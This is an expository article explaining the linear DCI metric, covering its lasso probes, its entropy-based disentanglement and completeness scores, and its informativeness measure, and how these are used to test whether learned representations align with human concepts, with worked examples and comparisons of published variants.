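# Linear DCI: measuring with linear probes whether learned representations align with human concepts

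## What does it mean for a learned representation to align with human concepts?

Linear DCI measures how well the numbers inside a trained machine-learning model correspond, one by one, to concepts that people use, such as the size or colour of an object. DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, three scores that Eastwood and Williams introduced in 2018. The method is called linear because it uses a linear regression to predict each concept from the model's numbers. The scores summarise the regression's coefficients and errors. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022), in *GlanceNets*, proposed using DCI to measure alignment, by which they mean a match between a model's internal representation and the concepts of the person who has to understand it.

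Interest in alignment comes from research on explaining AI models' decisions. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a red sports car "positive". Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) point out in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* that a map of the most influential pixels does not show whether the classifier relied on the car, its redness or its sportiness. Many newer methods therefore explain decisions through named concepts, but such an explanation misleads people if the number named "red" tracks something else. Aligning representations with human concepts is different from aligning an AI system's goals with human values, although Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) argue in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* that machines need to share human concepts before they can share human values.

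### Factors, representations and probes

The running example here borrows from two image datasets. *dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) contains 737,280 pictures of a single white shape, one for every combination of three shapes, six sizes, 40 orientations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. *3D Shapes Dataset* (Burgess and Kim, 2018) also varies the object's colour and records it as a number. In the running example, each image shows one shape and has three labels: its size, from 0.5 to 1; its horizontal position, from 0 at the left edge to 1 at the right; and its colour, from 0 for blue to 1 for red.

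The labelled properties are called *factors* and written $G_1, \dots, G_K$, so $K = 3$ in the example. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers $M = (M_1, \dots, M_L)$, the image's *representation*, and each entry $M_j$ is one *dimension*. Training often doesn't determine what a dimension stands for. For instance, an autoencoder learns to compress an image into a few numbers from which it can rebuild the image, and any numbers that make this possible satisfy the training objective.

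A *linear probe* is a small model that researchers fit after training, with the network itself frozen, to predict a factor from the representation:

$$\hat{G}_i = b_i + w_{1i} M_1 + \dots + w_{Li} M_L.$$

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites Alain and Bengio (2017) as an early and influential example of linear probing. They used linear classifiers, which they called "probes", to study the intermediate layers of networks. For a factor with numerical values, the probe is a linear regression, usually scored by $R^2$, the share of the factor's variance that the predictions explain. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

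### The two conditions

Marconato and colleagues call a representation aligned if each dimension that people are supposed to understand has the form

$$M_j = \mu_j(G_{\pi(j)}, N_j).$$

Here $\pi(j)$ identifies the one factor that dimension $j$ encodes, $N_j$ is independent random noise, and $\mu_j$ is the function that turns the factor and noise into a number. They then impose two conditions.

- **D1.** As long as the factor $G_{\pi(j)}$ stays fixed, $M_j$ does not change, even when someone forcibly changes all the other factors. Every factor that people understand must also have at least one dimension.
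- **D2.** The function $\mu_j$ is *monotonic* on average over the noise. As the factor increases, the expected value of $M_j$ either always rises or always falls.

Suppose $M_1$ encodes size. D1 requires $M_1$ to stay the same when the shape moves across the image and changes colour but its size stays at 0.7. D2 requires the average value of $M_1$ to always increase or always decrease as the shape grows from 0.5 to 1.

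The word "forcibly" matters because factors can be correlated in the data. If most of the large shapes in a collection were red, a dimension that encodes only size would still correlate with colour. It would not violate D1, which concerns what happens when someone changes the colour and leaves the size alone. The definition assumes that one factor can be changed without affecting the others. Marconato and colleagues need a broader definition for factors that influence one another, as when heating a piece of metal changes its colour.

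An aligned representation may encode the same factor in several dimensions. For example, a representation with one dimension for temperature in Celsius and another for Fahrenheit can be aligned, since a person can trace both numbers back to temperature. Alignment therefore does not require completeness, the part of DCI that measures whether each factor is encoded in a single dimension.

### Name transfer

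Marconato and colleagues argue for these two conditions with a thought experiment they call name transfer. A person has knobs that each control one factor in the world, and a display of the model's representation. The person turns the size knob, sees $M_1$ increase while the dimensions for position and colour stay constant, and names $M_1$ "size". If $M_1$ blended size and colour, both knobs would change it and neither name would fit, which is why they require D1. They require D2 because the person must also be able to see how $M_1$ changes, and so anticipate what another turn of the knob will do.

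D2 is a judgement about what people can follow, and a different condition could have been chosen. Copying or rescaling a factor clearly preserves its meaning. Monotonic functions include both of these along with many curved ones, and Marconato and colleagues regard the condition as a conservative guarantee that an application can tighten. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) gives a separate reason for looking at direction. A size score of 1.3 means nothing by itself, because the units are arbitrary even among people, but the score has meaning because it goes up when someone enlarges the object. The paper's definition requires the model's score to rise whenever the person's does, whereas D2 also accepts a dimension that falls steadily as the shape grows.

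Some evidence suggests that people find such representations easier to name. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021) reports an experiment in which 15 participants used five sliders, one per dimension, to try to make a generated dSprites image match a target. They could skip a task after 30 seconds. Participants solved 75% of the tasks when the sliders controlled the true factors, 51% with a variational autoencoder, which partially separates the factors, and 15% with an ordinary autoencoder, which mixes them heavily. In a small pilot, one person named all five true factors on the first question. The slider comparison suggests that alignment as a whole helps, but it doesn't show how much D2 contributes, because the autoencoder's mixing already violates D1.

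### Why one factor per dimension is too weak

Marconato and colleagues prove that D1 alone is equivalent to *disentanglement*, an older and better-known property of representations. They use the definition from Suter and co-workers (2019), which is based on how far the distribution of $M_j$ moves when one factor is held fixed and the others are forced to new values. This distance is taken in the worst case over the new values, then averaged over the values of the fixed factor. A representation is disentangled if every dimension has some factor for which the result is exactly zero.

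Disentanglement does not restrict the shape of the function that links a factor to its dimension. The table shows three possible dimensions that encode the six sizes in dSprites and do not change with position or colour.

| Size of the shape | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Curved | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
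| Scrambled | 0.60 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

All three satisfy D1, and the straight and curved ones also satisfy D2. The scrambled dimension encodes only size, and a six-line lookup table could recover the size exactly. But a person who goes through the sizes in order sees the value drop, jump to its maximum, fall, rise and fall again. They could not say whether a high value means a large shape, or guess the value for a size they had not yet tried. A straight line fitted to the scrambled row explains less than 0.1% of the variance in size. D1 also permits a dimension that takes the same value for the smallest and the largest shape, in which case no lookup table could tell those two sizes apart.

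Every aligned representation is therefore disentangled, but some disentangled representations are not aligned. A measure that tests only for disentanglement would give the scrambled dimension a perfect score.

### Human concepts and dataset factors

So far we have treated the factors as human concepts, but the two can differ. Marconato and colleagues write $H$ for the concepts a particular person uses and $G$ for the factors that generate the data. A colour-blind observer may be unable to distinguish wavelengths that affect the image. Most people who buy apples do not understand the biological processes that make an apple look ripe, but they have the concept of "redness", which does not cause the apple's appearance. Concepts also vary between people. An explanation for a doctor may need the word "intraepithelial", which the patient may not understand.

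Ideally, a test of alignment would compare the representation with $H$, but nobody can observe $H$ directly. In their 2022 work on GlanceNets, Marconato and colleagues make what they call a critical assumption, that some of the factors in a dataset are understandable to the user and that the labels for these factors can stand in for the user's own concepts. This seems safe for the size and position of a shape, but much less so for medical images or for labels that strangers collected for another purpose. A score computed from the labels cannot show whether the assumption fails.

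Some labels also fit the definition badly. Square, ellipse and heart have no natural order, so it makes no sense to ask whether a dimension rises with shape. A network might use three dimensions for the three shapes, or describe a position by distance and angle where the dataset uses horizontal and vertical coordinates. People can understand both. For such cases, Marconato and colleagues offer a looser, block-wise definition, in which a group of dimensions may mix the factors of one group but must not depend on any others. D2 then requires that the person can follow the mapping and reverse it, and only user studies can determine whether they can.

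Marconato and colleagues do not claim that perfect alignment guarantees understanding, because people can still misread an explanation built from aligned concepts if they are inattentive or overloaded. They also do not think communication strictly requires perfect alignment. People can talk without agreeing exactly on what their words mean, and a model that sorts apples needs aligned concepts only for what appears in its explanations about apples. On this view, the degree of misalignment matters more than whether alignment is perfect, which is a reason to want a graded score.

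### Why an accurate probe does not settle the matter

The obvious way to get such a score is to fit a linear probe for each factor and report its accuracy. This tests whether the information is present in the representation as a whole, and says little about any single dimension. Suppose a network has just two dimensions,

$$M_1 = \text{size} + \text{position}, \qquad M_2 = \text{size} - \text{position}.$$

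Half the sum of the two dimensions equals the size, so a linear probe predicts size perfectly, with $R^2 = 1$, and another predicts position equally well. But changing either size or position changes both dimensions, so neither dimension can be labeled with just one of these concepts.

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues demonstrated the same effect in a real image classifier. They counted the distinct visual concepts, such as lamps or wheels, that individual units in a 256-unit layer detected. After a random rotation, which replaces each unit with a weighted mixture of all the units, the count fell by 80%. The rotation lost no information, since undoing it at the next step leaves every classification unchanged. A follow-up, *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022), found no such drop in networks modified to have no activation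 function at the rotated layer. This suggests that the activation function, which acts on each unit separately, ties concepts to single units in ordinary networks.

Linear probes can be highly accurate even on an untrained network, if it has enough features. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) simulated data with two factors and passed it through networks with random weights. At a width of about 100 units, linear probes recovered both factors almost perfectly, because nearly any smooth quantity can be approximated by a weighted sum of enough random features. Training still made a difference in the real image encoders they tested. On dSprites, probes reached an $R^2$ of 0.42 on a pretrained encoder and 0.16 on the same architecture with random weights. On the researchers' own benchmark of drawn scenes, the pretrained encoder scored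 0.88, but the random one reached 0.66 once they tuned the probe's regularization penalty.

Low accuracy is also inconclusive, because a representation may encode a factor in a form that a linear probe cannot recover, as the scrambled dimension does with size. Barbiero and colleagues found something similar when they asked three vision-language models to rank copies of a digit by redness. The rankings disagreed with one another and with the true order. For Moondream2, which made the most errors, they then used the model's own image encoder to match each image to its nearest reference image. This recovered the correct order, which shows that the encoder had captured redness.

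The probe's coefficients distinguish the aligned representation from the mixed one. If $M_1$ is size and $M_2$ is position, the probe for size has a coefficient of 1 on $M_1$ and 0 on $M_2$. For the mixed pair above, both coefficients are one half, and the probe is still perfectly accurate. Linear DCI measures this difference in coefficients.

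## How is linear DCI computed?

Linear DCI fits one sparse linear regression for each factor. Its three scores come from *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* by Eastwood and Williams (2018). Until then, researchers had mostly judged disentanglement by eye, for instance by varying one dimension of a generative model and looking at how the images changed. Eastwood and Williams wanted numbers they could use to compare models fairly.

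In DCI, a representation is ideal if each factor appears in exactly one dimension, possibly rescaled, and any spare dimensions carry no information about the factors. A regression that predicts the factors from such a representation needs only one dimension per factor, and a different one for each. Disentanglement and completeness measure how far the actual regression coefficients depart from this pattern. Informativeness measures how well the regression predicts the factors.

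Parts of the idea predate Eastwood and Williams. They recount that Glorot and co-workers (2011) had already fitted lasso regressions to a representation, but only to compare the important features visually. Yang and Amari (1997) measured how far a square matrix is from a permutation matrix (one with a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere) by comparing every entry with the largest one in its row and in its column. Eastwood and Williams used entropy instead, kept separate scores for rows and columns, and allowed a representation to have more dimensions than there are factors.

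Eastwood and Williams computed DCI scores with two kinds of probe, the lasso, which is a linear regression with an L1 penalty, and the random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Marconato and colleagues chose the linear version in their GlanceNets paper because most other disentanglement measures give little information about the simplicity of the function that maps a factor to its dimension in the representation.

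### Collecting and rescaling the data

The computation needs a trained network and $N$ inputs, each with a label for every factor. Each input's representation $M^{(n)}$ is paired with its labels $G^{(n)}$. Some networks, such as variational autoencoders, output a probability distribution for each dimension instead of a single number. For these, Eastwood and Williams used the distribution's mean.

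Researchers split the pairs into three parts for fitting the regressions, choosing the penalty strength and measuring the errors. Without separate test data, the accuracy would partly reflect how well the probe had memorised its examples. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) used 10,000 pairs for fitting and 5,000 for testing. In simulations with five factors, *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) found that the disentanglement score needed at least about 500 pairs to stabilise and was very uncertain below 200.

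The next step is rescaling, because a regression coefficient depends on the units of both the dimension and the factor. If the labels give position in millimetres instead of metres, the coefficients for position become 1,000 times larger even though the representation is the same. Eastwood and Williams therefore rescale each dimension and each factor by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A coefficient of 0.5 then means that raising the dimension by one standard deviation, with the other dimensions fixed, raises the predicted factor by half a standard deviation.

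### Fitting one lasso per factor

For each factor $G_i$, the lasso chooses the intercept $b_i$ and the coefficients $w_{1i}, \dots, w_{Li}$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(G_i^{(n)} - b_i - \sum_{j=1}^{L} w_{ji}\,M_j^{(n)}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{L} |w_{ji}|.$$

The first term is half the mean squared error of the predictions, and the second is the L1 penalty. The number $\lambda \ge 0$ sets the penalty's strength. With $\lambda = 0$, this is ordinary least-squares regression. The factor of one half is a convention, and getting the same result from software that leaves it out requires a different $\lambda$.

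The penalty sets some coefficients to exactly zero. Moving a coefficient away from zero by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises the penalty by $\lambda\varepsilon$ and lowers the error term by an amount roughly proportional to $\varepsilon$. If the error falls by less than the penalty rises, the coefficient stays at zero. A penalty on the squared coefficients would not have this effect, because it would rise in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$, which is negligible for small $\varepsilon$. It would leave small non-zero coefficients on almost every dimension, making the representation look more mixed than it is.

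Eastwood and Williams chose the $\lambda$ that gave the lowest prediction error on the validation data. Marconato and colleagues fixed it at 0.01 for CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. A larger $\lambda$ penalizes the coefficients more strongly and leaves fewer of them non-zero, which can change all three scores.

### From coefficients to disentanglement and completeness

The $K$ regressions together give one coefficient for every pair of a dimension and a factor. Their absolute values form the coefficient matrix $B$, with

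$$B_{ji} = |w_{ji}|.$$

Row $j$ shows how much dimension $M_j$ contributes to predicting each factor, and column $i$ shows which dimensions the probe uses to predict factor $G_i$. Taking absolute values discards the direction of the relationship, which is acceptable here because condition D2 allows a dimension to fall as the factor rises.

Disentanglement depends on the rows. To compute it, divide each row by its sum, so that its entries become shares that add up to 1:

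$$P_{ji} = \frac{B_{ji}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} B_{jk}}.$$

The spread of these shares is their *Shannon entropy*,

$$H_K(P_j) = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} P_{ji}\,\log_K P_{ji},$$

where a share of zero contributes nothing to the sum. Entropy measures uncertainty. Imagine drawing a factor at random, with the shares as probabilities. If one factor has the whole share, the outcome is certain and the entropy is 0. The entropy is largest when all the factors have equal shares, since every outcome is then equally likely.

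The logarithm's base only sets the scale of the entropy. With natural logarithms, the maximum entropy of $K$ shares is $\ln K$, which grows with the number of factors. Using base $K$ divides the entropy by $\ln K$, so the maximum is always 1. With three factors, shares of $(1, 0, 0)$ have an entropy of 0, shares of $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$ have 0.63, and equal shares have 1.

The score of dimension $j$ is one minus this entropy, and the overall disentanglement is a weighted average over the dimensions:

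$$D_j = 1 - H_K(P_j), \qquad \rho_j = \frac{\sum_{i} B_{ji}}{\sum_{j',i} B_{j'i}}, \qquad D = \sum_{j=1}^{L} \rho_j D_j.$$

The weight $\rho_j$ is the dimension's share of the sum of all coefficients. Eastwood and Williams introduced it to deal with unused dimensions. A network with ten dimensions may encode the factors in five of them and leave the rest almost unused. The nearly unused dimensions may have tiny coefficients spread over several factors, and a plain average would count them as much as the others. The shares are undefined for a row of zeros, but its weight is zero, so software can skip it.

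The base still affects the score for a given amount of mixing. A dimension that contributes equally to two factors and to no others has $D_j = 0$ if there are two factors, 0.37 if there are three and 0.70 if there are ten. Scores from datasets with different numbers of factors are therefore hard to compare.

Completeness repeats the calculation for the columns. Each column has $L$ entries, so the base of the logarithm is now $L$:

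$$Q_{ji} = \frac{B_{ji}}{\sum_{l=1}^{L} B_{li}}, \qquad C_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{L} Q_{ji}\,\log_L Q_{ji}, \qquad C = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} C_i.$$

$C_i$ is 1 if the probe predicts the factor from a single dimension, and 0 if it uses all $L$ dimensions equally.

A probabilistic reading in *Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations* by Dang-Nhu (2021) makes the formulas easier to remember. Divide $B$ by the sum of all its entries, and treat the result as the probabilities of drawing a pair that consists of a dimension $X$ and a factor $Y$. The probability of drawing dimension $j$ is then exactly $\rho_j$. The weighted average of the row entropies is what information theory calls the conditional entropy of $Y$ given $X$, so

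$$D = 1 - H_K(Y \mid X).$$

This is 1 minus the uncertainty about the factor that remains once we know the dimension. Swapping $X$ and $Y$ gives completeness, except that the conditional entropy weights each column by its share of the total, while the formula for $C$ above weights every factor equally.

### Informativeness

The last score does not use $B$. It compares the predictions $\hat G_i$ with the labels on the test data. Eastwood and Williams report the root-mean-square error relative to the factor's standard deviation,

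$$I_i = \frac{\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \big(\hat G_i^{(n)} - G_i^{(n)}\big)^2}}{\mathrm{sd}(G_i)},$$

where $N$ now counts the test pairs, and then average over the factors. An error of 0 is perfect. An error of 1 is no better than always predicting the factor's mean. For a single factor on the same test data, this error and $R^2$ carry the same information, since $R^2 = 1 - I_i^2$. For example, an error of 0.5 corresponds to an $R^2$ of 0.75.

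$D$ and $C$ do not account for these errors. If the probe barely predicts a factor, its few nonzero coefficients may still be concentrated on one dimension, so neither score means much without $I$. Marconato and colleagues call linear DCI maximal only if each dimension predicts just one factor and the predictions are accurate.

### A worked example

The GlanceNets appendix contains a small matrix that shows how $D$ and $C$ come apart. It has five dimensions and three factors, which we can take to be size, position and colour from the running example:

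| Row of $B$ | Size | Position | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $M_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $M_2$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $M_3$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $M_4$ | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| $M_5$ | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The probe predicts size mainly from $M_1$ and a little from $M_4$. It predicts position mainly from $M_3$ and a little from $M_5$, and colour from $M_2$ alone.

Every row has a single non-zero entry. Dividing by the row sum turns that entry into 1, whether it was 1 or 0.2, so every row has entropy 0 and a score of 1. The weights are $1/3.4 \approx 0.29$ for the first three dimensions and $0.2/3.4 \approx 0.06$ for the other two. Since all the row scores are 1, the weights make no difference and $D = 1$.

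The columns give a different result. The size column adds up to 1.2, so $M_1$ has a share of $5/6$ and $M_4$ a share of $1/6$. With five dimensions, the entropy is

$$-\tfrac56 \log_5 \tfrac56 - \tfrac16 \log_5 \tfrac16 \approx 0.09 + 0.19 = 0.28,$$

which gives size a completeness of 0.72. Position has the same shares and the same score, and colour scores 1. The average is

$$C \approx \frac{0.72 + 0.72 + 1}{3} \approx 0.81.$$

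We would expect this pattern from a representation that is aligned but redundant, such as the one that records temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. Marconato and colleagues therefore measure alignment with $D$, not $C$.

A small change to the matrix shows the effect of the weights. Suppose $M_4$ also contributes 0.2 to the prediction of colour, so that its row becomes $(0.2, 0, 0.2)$. The row now has two equal shares, so it scores 0.37. The other four rows still score 1, so a plain average of the five scores would be 0.87. But $M_4$ accounts for 0.4 of the matrix's total of 3.6, which gives it a weight of 0.11, so the weighted score is 0.93.

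### Differences between published versions

Papers that report "DCI" do not all compute the same thing. The table compares three descriptions that include a linear probe. The third, *DCI-ES* by Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), extends the original framework.

| | Eastwood and Williams | Marconato and colleagues | Eastwood and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of dimensions and factors | mean 0, variance 1 | from 0 to 1 | mean 0, variance 1 |
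| Columns of $B$ | as fitted | as fitted | each adds up to 1 |
| Name for $D$ | disentanglement | alignment | disentanglement |
| Accuracy score | relative error, best value 0 | 1 minus 6 times the mean squared error, best value 1 | 1 minus the expected loss, best value 1 |
| Name for the accuracy score | informativeness | explicitness | informativeness |

The names can be confusing because Eastwood and colleagues also have a score called explicitness, which measures how little probe capacity is needed to read out a factor. The accuracy score, informativeness, also changes direction between papers, so a value of 0.1 is good in the 2018 paper but bad in the 2022 extension.

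Making each column add up to 1 has no effect on $C$, which divides by the column sum anyway, but it can change $D$. Consider two dimensions and two factors, with

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.2 \\ 0 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The second factor has small coefficients because the probe hardly predicts it. As fitted, the matrix gives $D \approx 0.44$. If we first divide each column by its sum, the second column becomes $(0.5, 0.5)$, the first row becomes much more mixed, and $D$ drops to 0.31. Normalising the columns gives every factor equal weight in $D$, including factors that the representation barely encodes, while using the coefficients as fitted gives more weight to factors with large coefficients. Both choices are defensible, but a paper needs to state which one it uses.

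Completeness can be averaged over factors in two ways. The formula above uses a plain average, which matches how Eastwood and Williams report their results. Dang-Nhu, as well as Joshi and colleagues, instead weight each factor by its column's share of $B$. The two averages are equal if each column sums to 1. In the worked example, weighting lowers $C$ only slightly, from 0.81 to 0.80. The difference is larger when the probe cannot predict a factor at all and its column is zero. As Joshi and colleagues point out, a weighted average leaves that factor out, so its absence shows only in the accuracy score. For a plain average, the factor's completeness has to be set by convention.

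Some papers also transpose the matrix. In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, the rows are factors and the columns are dimensions, so disentanglement comes from the entropy of the columns. Code written for one layout but given the other will report completeness as disentanglement. Dang-Nhu, who uses random forests, sets any importance below 3% of its column's maximum to zero.

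### The two formulas in the GlanceNets paper

The GlanceNets paper itself contains two versions of the formula for alignment. The appendix divides each entry of $B$ by its row sum, as above, and subtracts the weighted entropy from 1. The main text gives

$$-\sum_j \rho_j \sum_i \bar b_{ji} \log \bar b_{ji}, \qquad \bar b_{ji} = \frac{b_{ji}}{\sum_{j'} b_{j'i}},$$

which divides by the column sum. The entries of a row then no longer add up to 1, so the inner sum is not the entropy of a distribution over factors. It is not completeness either, since the outer sum uses the weights of the rows. For the five-by-three matrix, and with logarithms in base 3, this expression comes to about 0.11 instead of 0. Subtracting it from 1 gives 0.89, although every dimension in the matrix predicts only one factor.

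Only the appendix formula gives $D$, and it is almost certainly the one Marconato and colleagues meant, because they state that the example matrix has an alignment of exactly 1, and their 2023 paper describes the score as the average dispersion of the coefficients for each machine dimension. The appendix also has an error in its formula for completeness, which omits the minus sign and the subtraction from 1. The discussion of the example makes sense only if we put them back.

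It is also unclear which of the published GlanceNets scores, if any, are linear DCI. For dSprites and MPI3D, a dataset of robotic arm images, Marconato and colleagues report using the evaluation code built into disentanglement_lib, a public software library. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, which comes from the same line of research as the library, describes a DCI procedure that fits gradient-boosted trees, which are ensembles of small decision trees. If Marconato and colleagues ran the library's code unchanged, their dSprites and MPI3D scores come from a non-linear probe.

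For CelebA they wrote their own version. They merged the hair attributes into one concept and predicted it with a lasso. They predicted the other five attributes, which are binary, using logistic regression with an L1 penalty, then combined all the coefficients into a six-by-six matrix. The matrix mixes units, because a lasso coefficient is a change in the predicted value and a logistic coefficient is a change in the log-odds. Since $D$ compares entries along a row, it compares these two quantities directly. Dividing each column by its sum would have reduced the problem.

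### What counts as zero accuracy?

The GlanceNets accuracy score needs some care as well. Marconato and colleagues define it as

$$\text{explicitness} = 1 - 6 \cdot \text{MSE},$$

where MSE is the mean squared error on factors rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. They explain the 6 by noting that random guessing has an error of $1/6$. This is correct if both the factor and the guess are independent and uniform on $[0, 1]$. Each has a variance of $1/12$, and the expected squared difference between them is the sum of the two variances.

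But random guessing is a weak baseline, because a probe that finds nothing useful in the representation sets all its coefficients to zero and predicts the factor's mean every time. For a uniform factor, the error is then the factor's variance, $1/12$, and the score is $1 - 6/12 = 0.5$. The table compares the different accuracy scores for a uniform factor.

| Prediction | Mean squared error | Relative error (2018) | $R^2$ | $1 - 6 \cdot \text{MSE}$ |
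|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always exact | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Typical error of half a standard deviation | 1/48 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Always the mean | 1/12 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Random number between 0 and 1 | 1/6 | 1.41 | −1 | 0 |

For a uniform factor, the explicitness score equals $(1 + R^2)/2$, so it ranges from 0.5 for a useless probe to 1 for a perfect one. A score of 0.6 corresponds to an $R^2$ of only 0.2, though it may look like moderate success.

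For other factors the baseline is different, because always predicting the mean scores $1 - 6\,\mathrm{Var}(G_i)$. The six equally common sizes in dSprites, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, have a variance of about 0.117, which gives a baseline of 0.3. A label that is 0 for half the images and 1 for the other half has a variance of 0.25 and a baseline of −0.5. For an attribute present in 2% of images, the baseline is 0.88.

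The explicitness score still ranks two models correctly on the same factor and test data, since it rises whenever the error falls. However, its absolute value is misleading, and averaging it over several factors mixes different baselines. Replacing the fixed 6 with the reciprocal of the factor's variance turns the score into $R^2$, so the constant guess scores 0 for every factor. Dang-Nhu's informativeness has a similar problem. It divides the error by the overall magnitude of the factor's values instead of their spread around the mean, so for a uniform factor on $[0, 1]$ a constant guess has an error of 0.5 instead of 1. Centring the factor first solves this.

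## What does the dispersion of the coefficients tell us?

Each row of the coefficient matrix $B$ corresponds to a dimension of the representation, and each column to a factor. A row is concentrated if the probe uses that dimension to predict a single factor, and spread out if it uses the dimension for several. A column is concentrated if the probe uses only one dimension to predict that factor. Unless stated otherwise, the examples in this section assume independent factors with mean 0 and variance 1, plenty of data, and a penalty too small to matter.

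### Rows and the effective number of factors

Normalised entropy is hard to picture, but it converts easily into a number of factors. Suppose a dimension contributes equally to $m$ of the $K$ factors and not at all to the rest. Its entropy is then $\log_K m$, and raising $K$ to this power gives back $m$. The same formula works for uneven rows and gives the *effective number of factors* that the dimension serves:

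$$n_j = K^{H_K(P_j)} = K^{1 - D_j}.$$

| Shares of size, position and colour | Entropy | $D_j$ | Effective number of factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1.9 |
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 2 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Eastwood and colleagues describe $D$ as measuring the average number of factors that a dimension captures. The effective number makes this description exact, since $K^{1-D}$ is the weighted geometric mean of the $n_j$. The effective number is also easier to compare between datasets, because a dimension that captures two factors equally has an effective number of 2 however many factors the dataset has.

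The score of 0.42 in the second row of the table may look surprisingly low, since size has 80% of the total. Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019) object to this property of entropy in *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*. In their example with 11 factors, each dimension has a share of 0.8 on its own factor and 0.02 on each of the other ten. They consider this representation disentangled, since every dimension mainly reflects one factor and reflects the others equally poorly, but its score is 0.6.

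The score depends on how the remaining 20% is distributed. If it all fell on one other factor, the score would be 0.79 and the effective number would drop from 2.6 to 1.6. Someone trying to name the dimension would probably choose the same name either way. Both cases violate condition D1, which forbids any dependence on a second factor. A middling $D_j$ can therefore mean either that a dimension has one dominant factor with faint traces of many others or that it has a few factors of similar importance, and we have to look at the row itself to see which.

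### Columns and copies of a concept

For columns, $L^{1-C_i}$ is likewise the effective number of dimensions the probe uses for factor $i$. In the five-by-three matrix from the GlanceNets appendix, size has a completeness of 0.72, which corresponds to 1.6 dimensions.

The next table shows that $D$ and $C$ can differ in either direction. It uses only size and position, so $K = 2$.

| Representation | Rows of $B$ | $D$ | $C$ | Average $R^2$ |
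|---|---|---|---|---|
| size; position | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| two noisy copies of size; position | (0.5, 0), (0.5, 0), (0, 1) | 1 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| size + position; pure noise | (0.71, 0.71), (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| size + position; size − position | (0.71, 0.71), (0.71, 0.71) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the second representation, each copy of size has its own random noise, with a tenth of the variance of size. Averaging the copies cancels some of this noise, so the best probe uses both dimensions to predict size, and $C$ falls. $D$ stays at 1 because neither copy helps to predict position. In the third representation, the probe predicts both factors from the same single dimension, so $C = 1$ but $D$ falls.

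A single combined score would hide the difference between mixing factors and copying them. Only mixing conflicts with alignment, since the definition by Marconato and colleagues allows copies. In an example from Sepliarskaia and colleagues, four dimensions record a rectangle's length, length squared, width and width cubed. Each dimension depends on one factor and rises with it, so the representation is aligned, although it is not complete.

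Sometimes a low $C$ is due to the nature of the factor. Eastwood and Williams tested their scores on images of a teapot seen from all directions. Because 0 and 360 degrees are the same viewing angle, a single dimension cannot represent it without a jump. The models they trained spread the angle over several dimensions, some of which resembled its sine and cosine. Encoding an angle by its sine and cosine lowers completeness without mixing factors. These dimensions still aren't aligned in the strict sense, since a sine rises and falls as the angle increases.

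### Perfect predictions from a fully mixed representation

The last representation in the table has the lowest possible $D$ and $C$ and the highest possible accuracy. This can happen with any number of factors. Suppose the representation is a linear mixture of the factors, $M = AG$, where $A$ is an invertible square matrix. Then $G = A^{-1}M$, so a linear probe can recover every factor exactly. If all the entries of $A^{-1}$ also have the same magnitude once we rescale the dimensions, every row of $B$ is uniform and $D = 0$.

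Eastwood and colleagues therefore use evenly mixed labels as a test case. Predictions are perfect and $D$ is 0 in theory, though the values of $D$ they measured were slightly higher. The mixing has to be even in the inverse matrix, because with three or more factors, a matrix with nearly equal entries can have an inverse with quite unequal entries.

A low $D$ is therefore not evidence that a network has failed to learn the factors, or that they would be hard for another model to use. A linear classifier could do anything with the mixed representation that it could do with the original factors. The mixing matters to someone who wants to interpret each dimension separately.

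### The choice of axes

Since mixing changes $D$ without changing the information, $D$ depends on the axes in which we write the representation. A rotation shows how strongly. Start with $M_1$ as size and $M_2$ as position, and turn the axes by an angle $\theta$:

$$M_1 = \cos\theta \cdot \text{size} + \sin\theta \cdot \text{position}, \qquad M_2 = -\sin\theta \cdot \text{size} + \cos\theta \cdot \text{position}.$$

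| Rotation | 0° | 5° | 10° | 20° | 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger share in each row | 1 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.5 |
| $D$ | 1 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
| $R^2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

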